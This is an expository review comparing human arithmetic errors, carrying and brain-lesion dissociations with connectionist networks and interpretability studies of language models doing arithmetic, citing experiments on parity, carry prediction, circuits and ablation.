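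McCloskey and Lindemann's MATHNET (1992) made occasional slips. It represents each factor with a bar of three active nodes, so the bars for 7 and 8 overlap. Separate groups of nodes give the tens and units digits of the answer. All nodes can take intermediate values at first, then the network "cools" over 16 steps until each node is either on or off. With all 16 steps, three trained copies got almost every problem right. When McCloskey and Lindemann skipped the first five steps to imitate time pressure, the networks made errors on 2.7% of trials.

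Dallaway's network in *Memory for Multiplication Facts* instead has one output node for each product. Activation builds up gradually, and the network answers as soon as one node passes a threshold that varies at random. For 3 × 8, the node for 27 becomes active before the node for 24 becomes more active, so a low threshold can lead the network to answer 27. The table compares the errors of the two networks with those of the adults in Campbell and Graham's study, as percentages of all errors.

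| | Operand-related | Table-related | Outside the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 79.1 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| MATHNET | 78.7 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Dallaway's network | 86.5 | 13.5 | 0 |

MATHNET gave too many answers that are not in the multiplication tables, often by combining the right tens digit with the units digit of a related product. For 6 × 8, combining the tens digit of 48 with the units digit of 54 would give 44. Dallaway's network could not give such answers because it had no nodes for them. People are faster on ties and multiples of 5, but MATHNET was not. Neither network had learned addition, so either could give the sum instead of the product only by coincidence.

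Christianson and Becker came closest to matching people's mix of errors with a network that translates between a rough code for size and an exact code for digits. Of its errors, 65.9% were operand-related and 20.0% were close misses, almost the same as in Girelli and colleagues' data. But the network had learned only 32 problems and was wrong on 27% of trials. In ten attempts at 6 × 8, it gave the right answer once, 44 three times, 49 and 64 twice each, and 40 and 42 once each. Christianson and Becker acknowledged that they did not clearly understand which parts of the design produced this mix of errors.

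These networks have quite different designs, but most of their errors are operand-related, probably because each network represents similar problems in similar ways. When Dallaway gave each digit its own input node, with no overlap between neighbouring digits, the errors were less like people's. The large share of operand-related errors is therefore weak evidence for any particular model of memory. The rarer errors are more informative because they differ between networks.

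### Odd and even products

A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so about three quarters of products are even. People seem sensitive to this when they check an answer. They usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, according to earlier studies that Keha, Klotsvog and colleagues (2024) cite in *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*. In a study by Lemaire and Fayol, people relied on parity more when the problems were harder and when the proposed answer appeared sooner after the problem. Domahs and colleagues interpret this as a race between remembering the product and quickly checking whether the answer is plausible.

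People also use the rule that multiples of 5 end in 0 or 5. Masse and Lemaire, in *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?*, found that people rejected an answer faster when it broke either this rule or the parity rule. They rejected answers that broke both, such as 142 for 29 × 5, no faster than answers that broke one, so people probably don't add up the evidence from the two rules.

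But people may not be applying a parity rule. If they were, they should quickly reject 7 × 9 = 64, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Lochy, Seron and colleagues (2000), in *The odd-even effect in multiplication*, tested 50 people and found that they were slow to reject false even answers, including when both factors were odd. The researchers concluded that even answers seem plausible because most products are even.

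Keha and colleagues found a parity effect in a task that required no arithmetic. Students named the colour of equations and took longer when a wrong answer had the right parity, as in 4 × 3 = 14, than when it did not, as in 4 × 3 = 13. Familiarity could explain this too, since a wrong answer with the right parity is usually even. The students were no slower on correct equations than on incorrect ones, so they showed no sign of having recalled the product.

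Parity may have little influence on the answers people produce themselves. An error that changes one factor by 1 always gives the right parity when both factors are even, as in 6 × 8, and the wrong parity when both are odd, as in 7 × 9. When one factor is odd and the other is even, half of these errors have the right parity. If people made all such errors equally often, they would get the parity right only about half the time.

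### Errors in small language models

In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems. The set included every problem with factors of one or two digits, and random samples of larger problems up to three digits by four. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models always gave their most likely answer. The researchers checked each digit of the answers. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one, so a wrong digit picked at random would match its parity 44.4% of the time.

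| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

For 47 × 68 = 3,196, an error of this kind would give 3,176 rather than 3,186. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, far too many for the match to be a coincidence. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, which would be about 35 for 47 × 68.

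This is not the human parity effect, because whether a number is odd or even depends on its units digit. In the units column, 89.8% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the right parity, but the model writes even digits there so often that 79.1% would be expected from that alone. This preference for even digits is closer to the familiarity that Lochy and colleagues propose.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, perhaps with a circular code. But a circle with period 2 for the whole number would give only the parity of the units digit. To track the parity of the tens digit, the model would need a separate code for that digit or a circle with period 20. The researchers did not look inside the models, so their results cannot show whether Qwen3.5-2B has either.

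Qwen3.5-2B's errors were different in the highest columns, where 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands were off by one, compared with about 20% by chance. An error of one always changes a digit's parity, so the parity effect disappears there. Bolton and colleagues suspect that noise from carries builds up in these columns, and the models did worse on problems with more carries. But the account of addition errors as noise around carries fitted two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line did. The errors could also come from a good but imperfect estimate of the answer's size, which would often make a leading digit wrong by one.

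It is unclear why Llama and Gemma show no parity effect. Tokenization does not fully explain it, because Gemma splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen does, and Llama still showed no effect when the researchers put spaces between the digits to split them the same way. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate, since a model that mostly guesses would match parity only by chance. But Qwen3.5-2B also got most products of two three-digit numbers wrong, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits in those products still had the right parity. The cause is therefore more likely to be something about how the Qwen models were built or trained.

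### Testing models on 6 × 8

No published study appears to have sorted a language model's errors on single-digit problems into the classes used for people's errors. Bolton and colleagues included all 81 problems from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 but analysed the errors by column. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) sorted mistakes in four-digit multiplication into carrying errors and wrong single digits. Levy and Geva found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors in adding four to eight numbers affected only one digit of the answer.

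For 6 × 8, different kinds of error lead to different answers. Confusion with a neighbouring problem could give 54, a single wrong digit could give 58, and a slightly wrong estimate of size could give 47. Most current models rarely get this problem wrong, so a test should measure how much probability they give to each wrong answer. Llama 3 would write any of these answers as one token, so a single pass provides all the probabilities. For a class of wrong answers C, the share is

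share(C) = Σ P(r) for r in C / Σ P(r) for all r ≠ 48

where r ranges over the numbers from 1 to 99. Researchers could then compare the shares with those of Campbell and Graham's adults.

Some numbers are more common in text than others, which could distort the shares. To control for this, researchers could compare the probability of the same wrong answer in two problems. For example, 54 is closer to 7 × 7 = 49 than to 6 × 8 = 48, but it shares a factor only with 6 × 8. If a model assigns 54 a higher probability for 6 × 8 than for 7 × 7, and similar pairs show the same pattern, shared factors probably influence its answers.

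Even then, the model might not be retrieving stored products. A neuron that raises all multiples of 6 whenever one factor is 6 would also favour 42 and 54 as wrong answers to 6 × 8. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the model further on 6 × 9 = 54. If stored answers compete, 54 should become a more likely wrong answer to 6 × 8, while 42 should change little. If the training mainly strengthens neurons for multiples of 6, both should become more likely.

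## Carrying

To add 478 and 356 on paper, people start with 8 + 6 = 14, write the 4 and carry the 1 into the tens column. If r_i is the sum of the digits in column i, with the units as column 0, and c_i is the carry into that column, then the answer's digit and the next carry are

s_i = (r_i + c_i) mod 10

c_{i+1} = ⌊(r_i + c_i) / 10⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and c_0 is 0. Each carry depends on the one before it, so someone who works from right to left has to remember only one small number at a time. A language model that writes one digit per token starts at the other end. Before it writes the 8 of 834, it has to know whether the tens column produces a carry, and that can depend on the units.

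When two numbers are added, whether a column receives a carry usually depends only on the column to its right. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 8 or less never does. A column whose digits sum to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so in long numbers about 10% of carries depend on more than one column to the right, 1% on more than two, and 0.1% on more than three.

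### What people have to remember

People are slower and make more mistakes on sums that need a carry. Psychologists call this the carry effect and often attribute it to the load on working memory, the limited store for information in current use. In Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model, working memory includes a phonological loop, which holds words by silently repeating them, and a central executive, which controls attention.

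Furst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, tested what each component contributes by giving students a second task while they added three-digit numbers, writing the units first. When the numbers disappeared after four seconds, repeating "the" once a second, which occupies the phonological loop, roughly doubled the students' errors (from 16.0% to 32.4%). The repetition made no difference when the numbers stayed on the screen, so the loop seems to hold the problem itself.

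In a second experiment, the numbers always stayed visible, and the harder second task was to alternate between letters and weekdays ("D, Friday, E, Saturday"). The table shows the percentage of answers that 24 students got wrong.

| Second task | No carry | One carry | Two carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Repeating "the" | 0 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Alternating letters and weekdays | 1.0 | 30.2 | 44.8 |

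Alternating between letters and weekdays hardly affected sums without a carry, so recalling single-digit sums seems to need little attention. Students also made more mistakes in the letters and weekdays when the sum had more carries. The extra time these sums take does not seem to explain the mistakes, because a third experiment found that students who did only the alternating task got no significantly worse between 15 seconds and a minute.

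Furst and Hitch suggest that carrying takes attention because people have to interrupt the routine of adding column after column. In the third experiment, 56.7% of errors were forgotten carries and 9.1% were unneeded carries, as one would expect if people tend to continue the routine. But people might also keep a mental marker for the carry and lose it while they keep track of their place in two other sequences. People made slightly more errors while repeating "the", which suggests that the phonological loop may help to hold the carried 1, but the increase fell just short of significance.

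Carrying is probably difficult for reasons beyond working memory. A review by Artemenko and Nuerk (2025), *Empirical and conceptual relations of the carry effect in addition*, also lists the need to keep tens and units in their places. *Language affects symbolic arithmetic in children* found a larger carry effect in children whose language names the units before the tens, as German does, even though the problems were written in digits.

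### All or nothing, or a matter of degree?

*Disentangling the carry effect in multi-digit addition* (2010) reported that the difficulty of an addition may depend on how large the sum of the units is, as well as on whether a carry is needed. On this view, 17 + 39 is harder than 24 + 37, although both need a carry, because 7 + 9 is larger than 4 + 7.

Klein, Willmes and colleagues repeated the experiment with brain imaging in *Categorical and continuous* (2010). Sixteen men chose between two answers to each of 96 additions. Response times rose by 44 milliseconds for each increase of one in the sum of the unit digits, and whether the problem needed a carry explained no significant further variation. But the two measures were so closely correlated (r = 0.86) that the analysis could easily have missed a separate effect of the carry.

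The imaging results suggest that the sum of the units and the need for a carry both matter. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a region involved in judging magnitude, increased with the sum of the units in both hemispheres. The need for a carry predicted activity in the basal ganglia and in Broca's area, a language region. Klein and colleagues conclude that the carry effect has a continuous part related to magnitude and an all-or-nothing part related to procedures and verbal memory. The separation is not very clean, because activity in Broca's area also increased with the sum. The statistical threshold was also lenient for so small a group.

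### How far ahead do models look?

A model that writes the highest digit first has to account for any carry before it has written the lower digits. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models predict the carry from only the next column to the right, and that their prediction is a guess when that column doesn't determine the carry.

Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token. Probes applied just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum did much better on the tens digit of the answer than on the units digit, which they identified less than 24% of the time in every layer (guessing gives 10%). In a second test, on five sets of 100 sums, the models were good at predicting the first digit when the tens column produced a carry by itself, as in 252 + 163. They were worse at predicting it when the tens digits summed to 9,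 whether the units supplied a carry (246 + 155) or not (256 + 142).

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following this rule would get 97.4% of first digits right. This treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common, but 9 is the most common. With random digits, the expected accuracy for k numbers, up to ten, is

1 − (k − 1) / 20

because k numbers can produce a carry as large as k − 1, which leaves k − 1 of the ten possible last digits of a column's sum uncertain. That gives 95% for two numbers and 85% for four. With one solved example in the prompt, Gemma got 98.0% of first digits right for two numbers and Mistral got 97.5%. These models therefore probably make some use of the units, which would also explain why the probes did better than chance.

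The problem remains when a model writes several digits at once. Llama-3-8B writes a six-digit answer as two tokens of three digits. In 111,721 + 111,435, the carry into the first token comes from the hundreds column, and Llama performed well on such sums. In 111,382 + 111,634, the carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, and Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which may look further ahead.

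### Circuits that carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, traced how carrying works in a small transformer trained only on arithmetic. The model has one layer and three attention heads, and it adds five-digit numbers. To find the thousands digit of the answer, it uses one head to get the last digit of the sum in the thousands column, a second to detect whether the hundreds column produces a carry or sums to exactly 9, and a third to detect whether the tens column produces a carry. The MLP then combines these results, perhaps by memorising the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, although Quirke and Barez did not test this step.

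This model can solve 45 + 55, but it does poorly on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, overcame this limit by using models with 2 or 3 layers and training data with many such carries. They trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them each made fewer than ten mistakes on a million problems.

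The accurate models classify each column as "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain" (a sum of 9). They then combine a column's value X with the value Y from the columns below it:

combine(X, Y) = Y if X is uncertain, and X otherwise

In 447 + 353, the tens digits sum to 9, so whether that column carries is uncertain until the units are added. The units carry, so the tens do too, and the answer starts with 8. In 447 + 352, the units sum to 9 and no lower column can add a carry, so neither the units nor the tens carry, and the answer starts with 7.

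Quirke and colleagues found the parts for this method in all 27 accurate models that could add. In one five-digit model, they kept the 48 attention heads and MLPs they had identified, counting each position separately, and fixed the other 104 at their average values. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random ones instead. In four models, they also changed only the signal for the carry that decided a digit, and that digit changed as predicted. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares a similar two-layer model to an electronic adder, in which one stage adds the digits and the next adds the carry.

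Transformers are therefore not inherently limited to a short look-ahead. Adding more hard examples did not fix the one-layer model, so depth matters, but Llama-3-8B has far more layers than these small models. Its short look-ahead more likely comes from its training, since long chains of 9s are rare unless someone adds them deliberately.

Another solution is to write the answer backwards, starting with the units. The model then never has to follow a chain of carries, because the digit it has just written shows whether a column that sums to 9 received a carry. If it wrote 0, a carry came in and must go on to the next column, and if it wrote 9, there is no carry. Quirke and colleagues cite work by McLeish and colleagues that achieved near-perfect addition with the lowest digit first. That work also added zeros to align the numbers and gave the model special information about each digit's position,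 so the digit order may not fully explain the result.

### Rounding a noisy carry

The three-way signal is a discrete code. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that general language models instead estimate a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and round it down. They tested Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For any column of a sum, the carry potential is

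Φ = Σ r_j / 10^j

where r_1 is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r_2 is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Without errors, rounding Φ down always gives the right carry. Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate contains random noise ε with a standard deviation of σ, so the carry it uses is

ĉ = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

In the hundreds column of 478 + 356, Φ is 12/10 + 14/100 = 1.34. The noise would have to shift it by at least 0.34 to change the carry. With σ = 0.05, that is almost seven standard deviations, so the sum is safe. In 447 + 352, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, and noise of just 0.01 produces a carry that should not be there. The chance of this is

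P(ε ≥ 0.01) = P(Z ≥ 0.2) ≈ 42%

The model would then start its answer with 8 instead of 7.

As predicted, Qwen3-4B made errors most often when Φ was close to a whole number and least often when it was about halfway between two. With noise of σ ≈ 0.05, the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT. In Qwen3-4B, the noise rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five.

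The fitted noise explains the number of errors less well. If every fractional part of Φ is equally likely, the predicted average error rate is about 0.8σ, or 4% of digits. Yet Qwen3-4B got about 14% of digits wrong in a later test on the same kind of sum. Either the noise is much larger for some digits, or many errors have another cause.

A short look-ahead would also produce errors near whole numbers, because a column that sums to 9 puts Φ between 0.90 and 1.08 in a three-digit sum. The two accounts give different chances of a wrong hundreds digit on particular sums. The table uses σ = 0.05, although the noise may be different for two short numbers.

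| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Φ | Looking one column ahead | Noisy rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 478 + 356 | 12 | 1.34 | 0% | about 0% |
| 447 + 352 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 441 + 350 | 9 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 461 + 341 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |

Wen and colleagues also looked at the activations in the last layer, which formed a cluster for each digit the model was about to write, with smaller groups inside for each carry. Columns with the same digit sum lay along a path from one cluster to the next, ordered by Φ, and most errors fell in the gaps between clusters. When the researchers pushed activations along such a path, the two examples near a boundary changed digit sooner than the two far from one. This is weak evidence that the model computes with Φ, because moving activations from one digit's cluster towards another's just before the output would change the answer under almost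 any account of how the model adds.

### Correcting errors from inside

If the model estimates the carry well and only rounds it badly, its activations should still contain the information needed to correct a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column's sum and another to read Φ. They kept the model's digit if it was consistent with the column's sum and a carry within 0.1 of the estimated Φ, and otherwise replaced it with the digit the probes implied.

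This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the right ones wrong. Without the tolerance of 0.1, those figures rose to 44% and 6%, so the overall gain was smaller. The carry was the weaker signal, since in a separate comparison without the tolerance, accuracy reached 96.0% when the researchers supplied the true carry but only 90.5% with the true column sum.

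The improvement doesn't depend on the theory of noisy rounding. A probe trained to predict the right digit raised accuracy to 89.1% in Qwen3-4B and did better than the two-probe method in Qwen3-8B. But these probes might have learned to do part of the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues checked for this in Gemma 2 2B, where probes could identify the correct first digit over 90% of the time even though the model got half of the problems wrong. The digits of the two numbers were readable by layer 5, but the correct answer became readable only much later. Probes that did the whole sum themselves should have succeeded earlier. Sun and colleagues think the probes most likely refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

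### Is this the gradual effect seen in people?

Both people and Qwen3-4B show a continuous influence on carrying, but the patterns differ. In the model, Φ for the tens digit of a two-digit sum is the unit sum divided by 10, so noisy rounding makes unit sums close to 10 the hardest and a sum of 16 easy. In Klein and colleagues' experiments, people's response times tended to keep rising as the units grew, so 7 + 9, which sums to 16, was harder than 4 + 7.

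The ordinary problem-size effect explains this more simply. People take longer to add 7 and 9 than 4 and 7 even when there is no tens column, and they do the same single-digit sums within longer problems. That could account for the continuous part of the human effect without a graded carry signal. Klein and colleagues fitted a straight line, though, so their analysis could have missed an additional peak near 10.

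People's errors also look different from those that noisy rounding would produce. Noise that is equally likely to go up or down should produce about as many needless carries as missing ones. Furst and Hitch used equal numbers of sums with zero, one and two carries, so students had as many chances to add a needless carry as to forget a real one. The students forgot carries about six times as often as they added needless ones.

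But these students wrote the units first, so they never had to predict a carry as Qwen3-4B does. A closer comparison would ask people to give the hundreds digit first. In 461 + 341, the tens digits add up to 10, so they produce a carry whatever the units are. Someone working with digits should therefore answer as easily as for 478 + 356. Someone relying on a rough sense of the total might hesitate between 7 and 8, because 802 is so close to 800.

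## What damage separates: brain lesions and ablation

Acalculia is the loss of the ability to calculate after brain damage. It affects roughly 30% of stroke survivors, according to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025). Many patients can still do some arithmetic. When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation.

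Dehaene and Cohen described such a case in 1991. Their patient, N., could not say whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5 but, according to Dehaene, knew it was less than 9. N. seemed to have lost exact arithmetic while keeping a rough sense of quantity. But ruling out 9 is easier than choosing between 3, 4 and 5, so damage to a single number system might have the same effect. His case also provides little evidence about where the brain handles magnitude. As Discover's *A Head for Numbers* explains, the damage covered so much of his left hemisphere that the right must be able to process magnitude to some extent too.

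### Patients with opposite difficulties

A double dissociation requires two patients, for example one who multiplies badly but subtracts well and another who does the reverse. Dehaene and Cohen reported such a pair in 1997. Patient BOO had lost verbal routines in general, including multiplication facts, while patient MAR had most trouble with subtraction. The triple-code model can explain both cases because it assigns multiplication facts to verbal memory and subtraction to the magnitude code.

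*Approximate quantities and exact number words* (Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) reports a wider set of tests on two new patients. BRI, a 45-year-old former secretary, had semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things mean. LEC, a 76-year-old retired midwife, had suffered a haemorrhage in the left parietal cortex. BRI got 77.8% of single-digit multiplications wrong but only 16.7% of subtractions, while LEC did worse at subtraction than at multiplication. BRI could still approximate and judge sets of dots. LEC was very slow to approximate and had trouble comparing numbers, whether they were shown as digits or dots.

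Both patients had other symptoms that make the results harder to interpret. About 60% of BRI's wrong products were the answer to the matching addition, such as 9 for 4 × 5, compared with less than 2% of errors in Campbell and Graham's healthy adults. BRI may have fallen back on addition when she couldn't recall a product, but she may also have forgotten what the multiplication sign meant. LEC had difficulty seeing a scene as a whole, which could explain her trouble with dots but less easily her trouble with digits.

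### What the opposite patterns prove

BRI's results alone could mean that multiplication is simply harder. The 31 healthy people in the study made mistakes on 4.3% of multiplications and 2.2% of subtractions, and a general decline might widen that gap. A patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation much less likely. Suppose that both operations depend on a single capacity r, which damage reduces:

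multiplication score = f(r)

subtraction score = g(r)

If multiplication and subtraction scores both rise with remaining capacity r, and patient A multiplies worse than patient B, then A must have less capacity left and cannot subtract better than B. If A does subtract better, difficulty alone can't explain the results, provided that f and g, the functions relating r to the two scores, are the same for both patients. They may not be, because people differ in how well they multiply and subtract before any damage. Researchers rarely have earlier test results to check this.

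A double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate module for each operation. If one group of neurons supplied 70% of what multiplication needs and 30% of what subtraction needs, and another group supplied the rest, losing either group would impair one operation much more than the other, although both groups serve both operations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 demonstration in which Plaut and Shallice produced opposite deficits by damaging an artificial network without separate modules.

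### Calculating with severe aphasia

If people calculate in words, losing language should disrupt their arithmetic. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", yet they could do much of the arithmetic:

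| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences like these (out of 100, chance 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Expressions with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

They also distinguished 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, where order matters just as it does in the sentences about the lion. Adults therefore don't need grammar to calculate, and they probably don't need number words either. S.A. matched spoken numbers from 20 to 100 with the right digits only 46% of the time, and S.O. could write the correct number word for only 14% of small quantities, yet both handled digits perfectly.

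These results are a problem for the idea that multiplication facts are always verbal. S.A. solved 36 problems from the 2, 5 and 10 times tables in 115 seconds, and 36 from the 13, 15 and 18 times tables in 508 seconds. The larger problems are harder anyway, but Varley and colleagues think the men still had stored facts, perhaps as digits. The men could write down intermediate steps, so the study provides less evidence about mental arithmetic. They had also learned arithmetic long before they lost language, so the study can't show whether a child could learn arithmetic without language.

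### From single cases to groups

Researchers write about patients like these because they are unusual. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* cites Varley and colleagues' men as exceptions and notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulty with numbers. Both findings can be true, because language and arithmetic could rely on different but neighboring parts of the brain, so that one stroke often damages both.

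Duricy and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in 104 people with left-hemisphere strokes. To measure exact skills, they combined two calculation tests with tests of writing numbers and pointing to numbers that the experimenter read aloud. They measured approximation by asking which of two clouds had more dots. Poor exact skills were associated with damage to a large area that included language regions, but this association disappeared once the analysis allowed for how severe each person's aphasia was. Approximation was not significantly related to aphasia.

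The link between exact skills and aphasia is partly built into the tests, since people need to understand number words to write or point to the numbers they hear. Duricy and colleagues suggest that this mix of tasks may explain why their results differ from those of Varley and colleagues, who mainly tested calculation. The exact tests also used digits and words while the approximate test used dots, so the difference between exact and approximate results might come from the symbols. No brain area was significantly linked to approximation after correction for the many areas tested.

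Differences in task difficulty can also mislead in group studies. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a systematic review, describes 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia who could still compare magnitudes fairly well but had much more trouble calculating. Without a group that shows the opposite pattern, this gap may only mean that comparing numbers is easier than calculating.

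### Arithmetic and grammar in language models

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked a similar question about five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, including sums in digits, sums in words, verb agreement and spelling out a sum without solving it. For each task, they estimated how much every connection between the model's components contributed to the answer, and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They measured the overlap between circuits A and B as

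overlap = connections in both A and B / connections in A or B

Most circuits overlapped little. The overlap was relatively high between sums written in digits and sums written in words, but not between calculating and spelling out the same expressions. Overlap therefore depended more on the task than on whether the expressions were in digits or words.

The researchers also tested whether a circuit from one task could perform another. For a sum such as 2 × 12 + 3, they kept the activations on the circuit's connections and replaced all the others with those from a different sum, such as 13 − 4 + 9. A score of 1 means the circuit favoured 27 over 18 as strongly as the whole model did, and 0 means it did no better than the model given the second sum. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

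| Circuit from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two arithmetic circuits are almost interchangeable and useless for verb agreement. But the spelling circuit did 80% as well on sums in digits as the arithmetic circuit for those sums. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a 2.5% circuit is larger than spelling needs and includes connections for other tasks. When they used the smallest circuit that could do each task, the spelling circuits became less useful for other tasks. The test was also fairly easy for Qwen3-8B because it covered only the first token of the answer. Qwen gives each digit its own token, so the model only had to prefer 2 over 1 as the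 first digit.

Another pair of tasks resembles the contrast in Varley and colleagues' patients. The model had to find either the operation to do first in an expression such as 6 + 2 × 5, or the main word in the innermost phrase of a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for each task scored above 0.55 on that task and below 0.2 on the other.

Kisako and colleagues kept one circuit and disrupted everything else, whereas a brain lesion removes one part of the system and shows whether the rest can still do the task. Their method can show that a circuit is enough for a task, but not that it is necessary, because another circuit may be able to do the same job.

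A double dissociation between operations may also be possible in a model. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Switching off the neurons unique to multiplication might reproduce BRI's pattern, and switching off those unique to subtraction might reproduce LEC's. But the percentages alone don't show that it would, because the neurons that operations share could contribute most to the model's answers.

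### Damaging a model in a useful way

Almost any large enough lesion makes a model worse at arithmetic, so researchers need to compare targeted lesions with random damage of the same size. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, where they tried to imitate two kinds of aphasia. Broca's aphasia makes speech halting and ungrammatical, while Wernicke's leaves it fluent but often meaningless. They damaged up to 2% of the components most closely linked to each type, which lowered a clinical language score more than random damage did.

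In OLMo, a standard transformer, both kinds of targeted damage led to similar scores. In OLMoE, which sends each token through 8 of 64 small "expert" networks in every layer, the scores differed more. But a difference in one overall score may only mean that one lesion was more severe. Showing a double dissociation would require two separate scores, with each lesion mainly lowering a different one.

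A lesion must also leave the model able to respond sensibly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates aphasia-like speech from "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless repetition. The researchers used it to search for attention heads whose removal would produce a chosen kind of aphasia-like speech, and succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target. The sets of heads for different kinds of aphasia overlapped considerably. A similar check for arithmetic would test whether the damaged model still answers with a number and writes normal sentences. Researchers should also test the damaged model on new sums, because a search can find a lesion that happens to affect only the problems used in that search.

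Ablation is far more precise than a stroke. Roll and colleagues damaged a single weight matrix W in one layer by setting a random fraction s of its weights to zero:

W′ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

A stroke can make a region seem important only because it also damaged an important region nearby. Even precise damage can mislead, because zeroing weights may put a model in a state that never occurred during training. The resulting errors may then be poor evidence of what those weights normally do. Roll and colleagues found similar results when they set the weights to their average instead, so this is less of a concern for their study. Even so, the models' mix of symptoms was very different from that of people with aphasia.

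People can compensate with undamaged regions and new strategies. In an earlier review, Duricy and colleagues found that only half of the patients with damage to the left intraparietal sulcus had trouble approximating, perhaps because the right hemisphere could take over. A model doesn't learn a new strategy unless someone retrains it, but it may have other components that can do the same job right away. Roll and colleagues saw no symptoms when they damaged only one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters.

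Brains and models also recover from damage differently. Some people regain abilities after a stroke without treatment, and Varley and colleagues tested their patients at least three years after the damage, when their brains had had time to reorganise. Restoring a model's weights only undoes the damage. A closer comparison would leave the components disabled, train the model further, and test which abilities return.

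### Approximate comparison and exact sums

A language model with N.'s pattern would lose exact addition but still compare numbers roughly, and one with the opposite pattern would do the reverse. Kisako and colleagues did not test for either pattern, because none of their ten tasks involved comparing magnitudes. Cacioli changed a magnitude direction while models compared numbers, and Zhu and colleagues did so while models added, but neither experiment measured the effect on the other task. None of these studies therefore shows that a language model can lose one ability and keep the other.

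A fair test would have to allow for guessing, which gives 50% on comparisons but almost 0% on exact sums. One way is to calculate how much of the original ability remains:

R = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy before damage − chance)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on both tasks, then after correcting for guessing, the model keeps only half of its ability to compare but 78% of its ability to add. Without this correction, the two losses would look equal.

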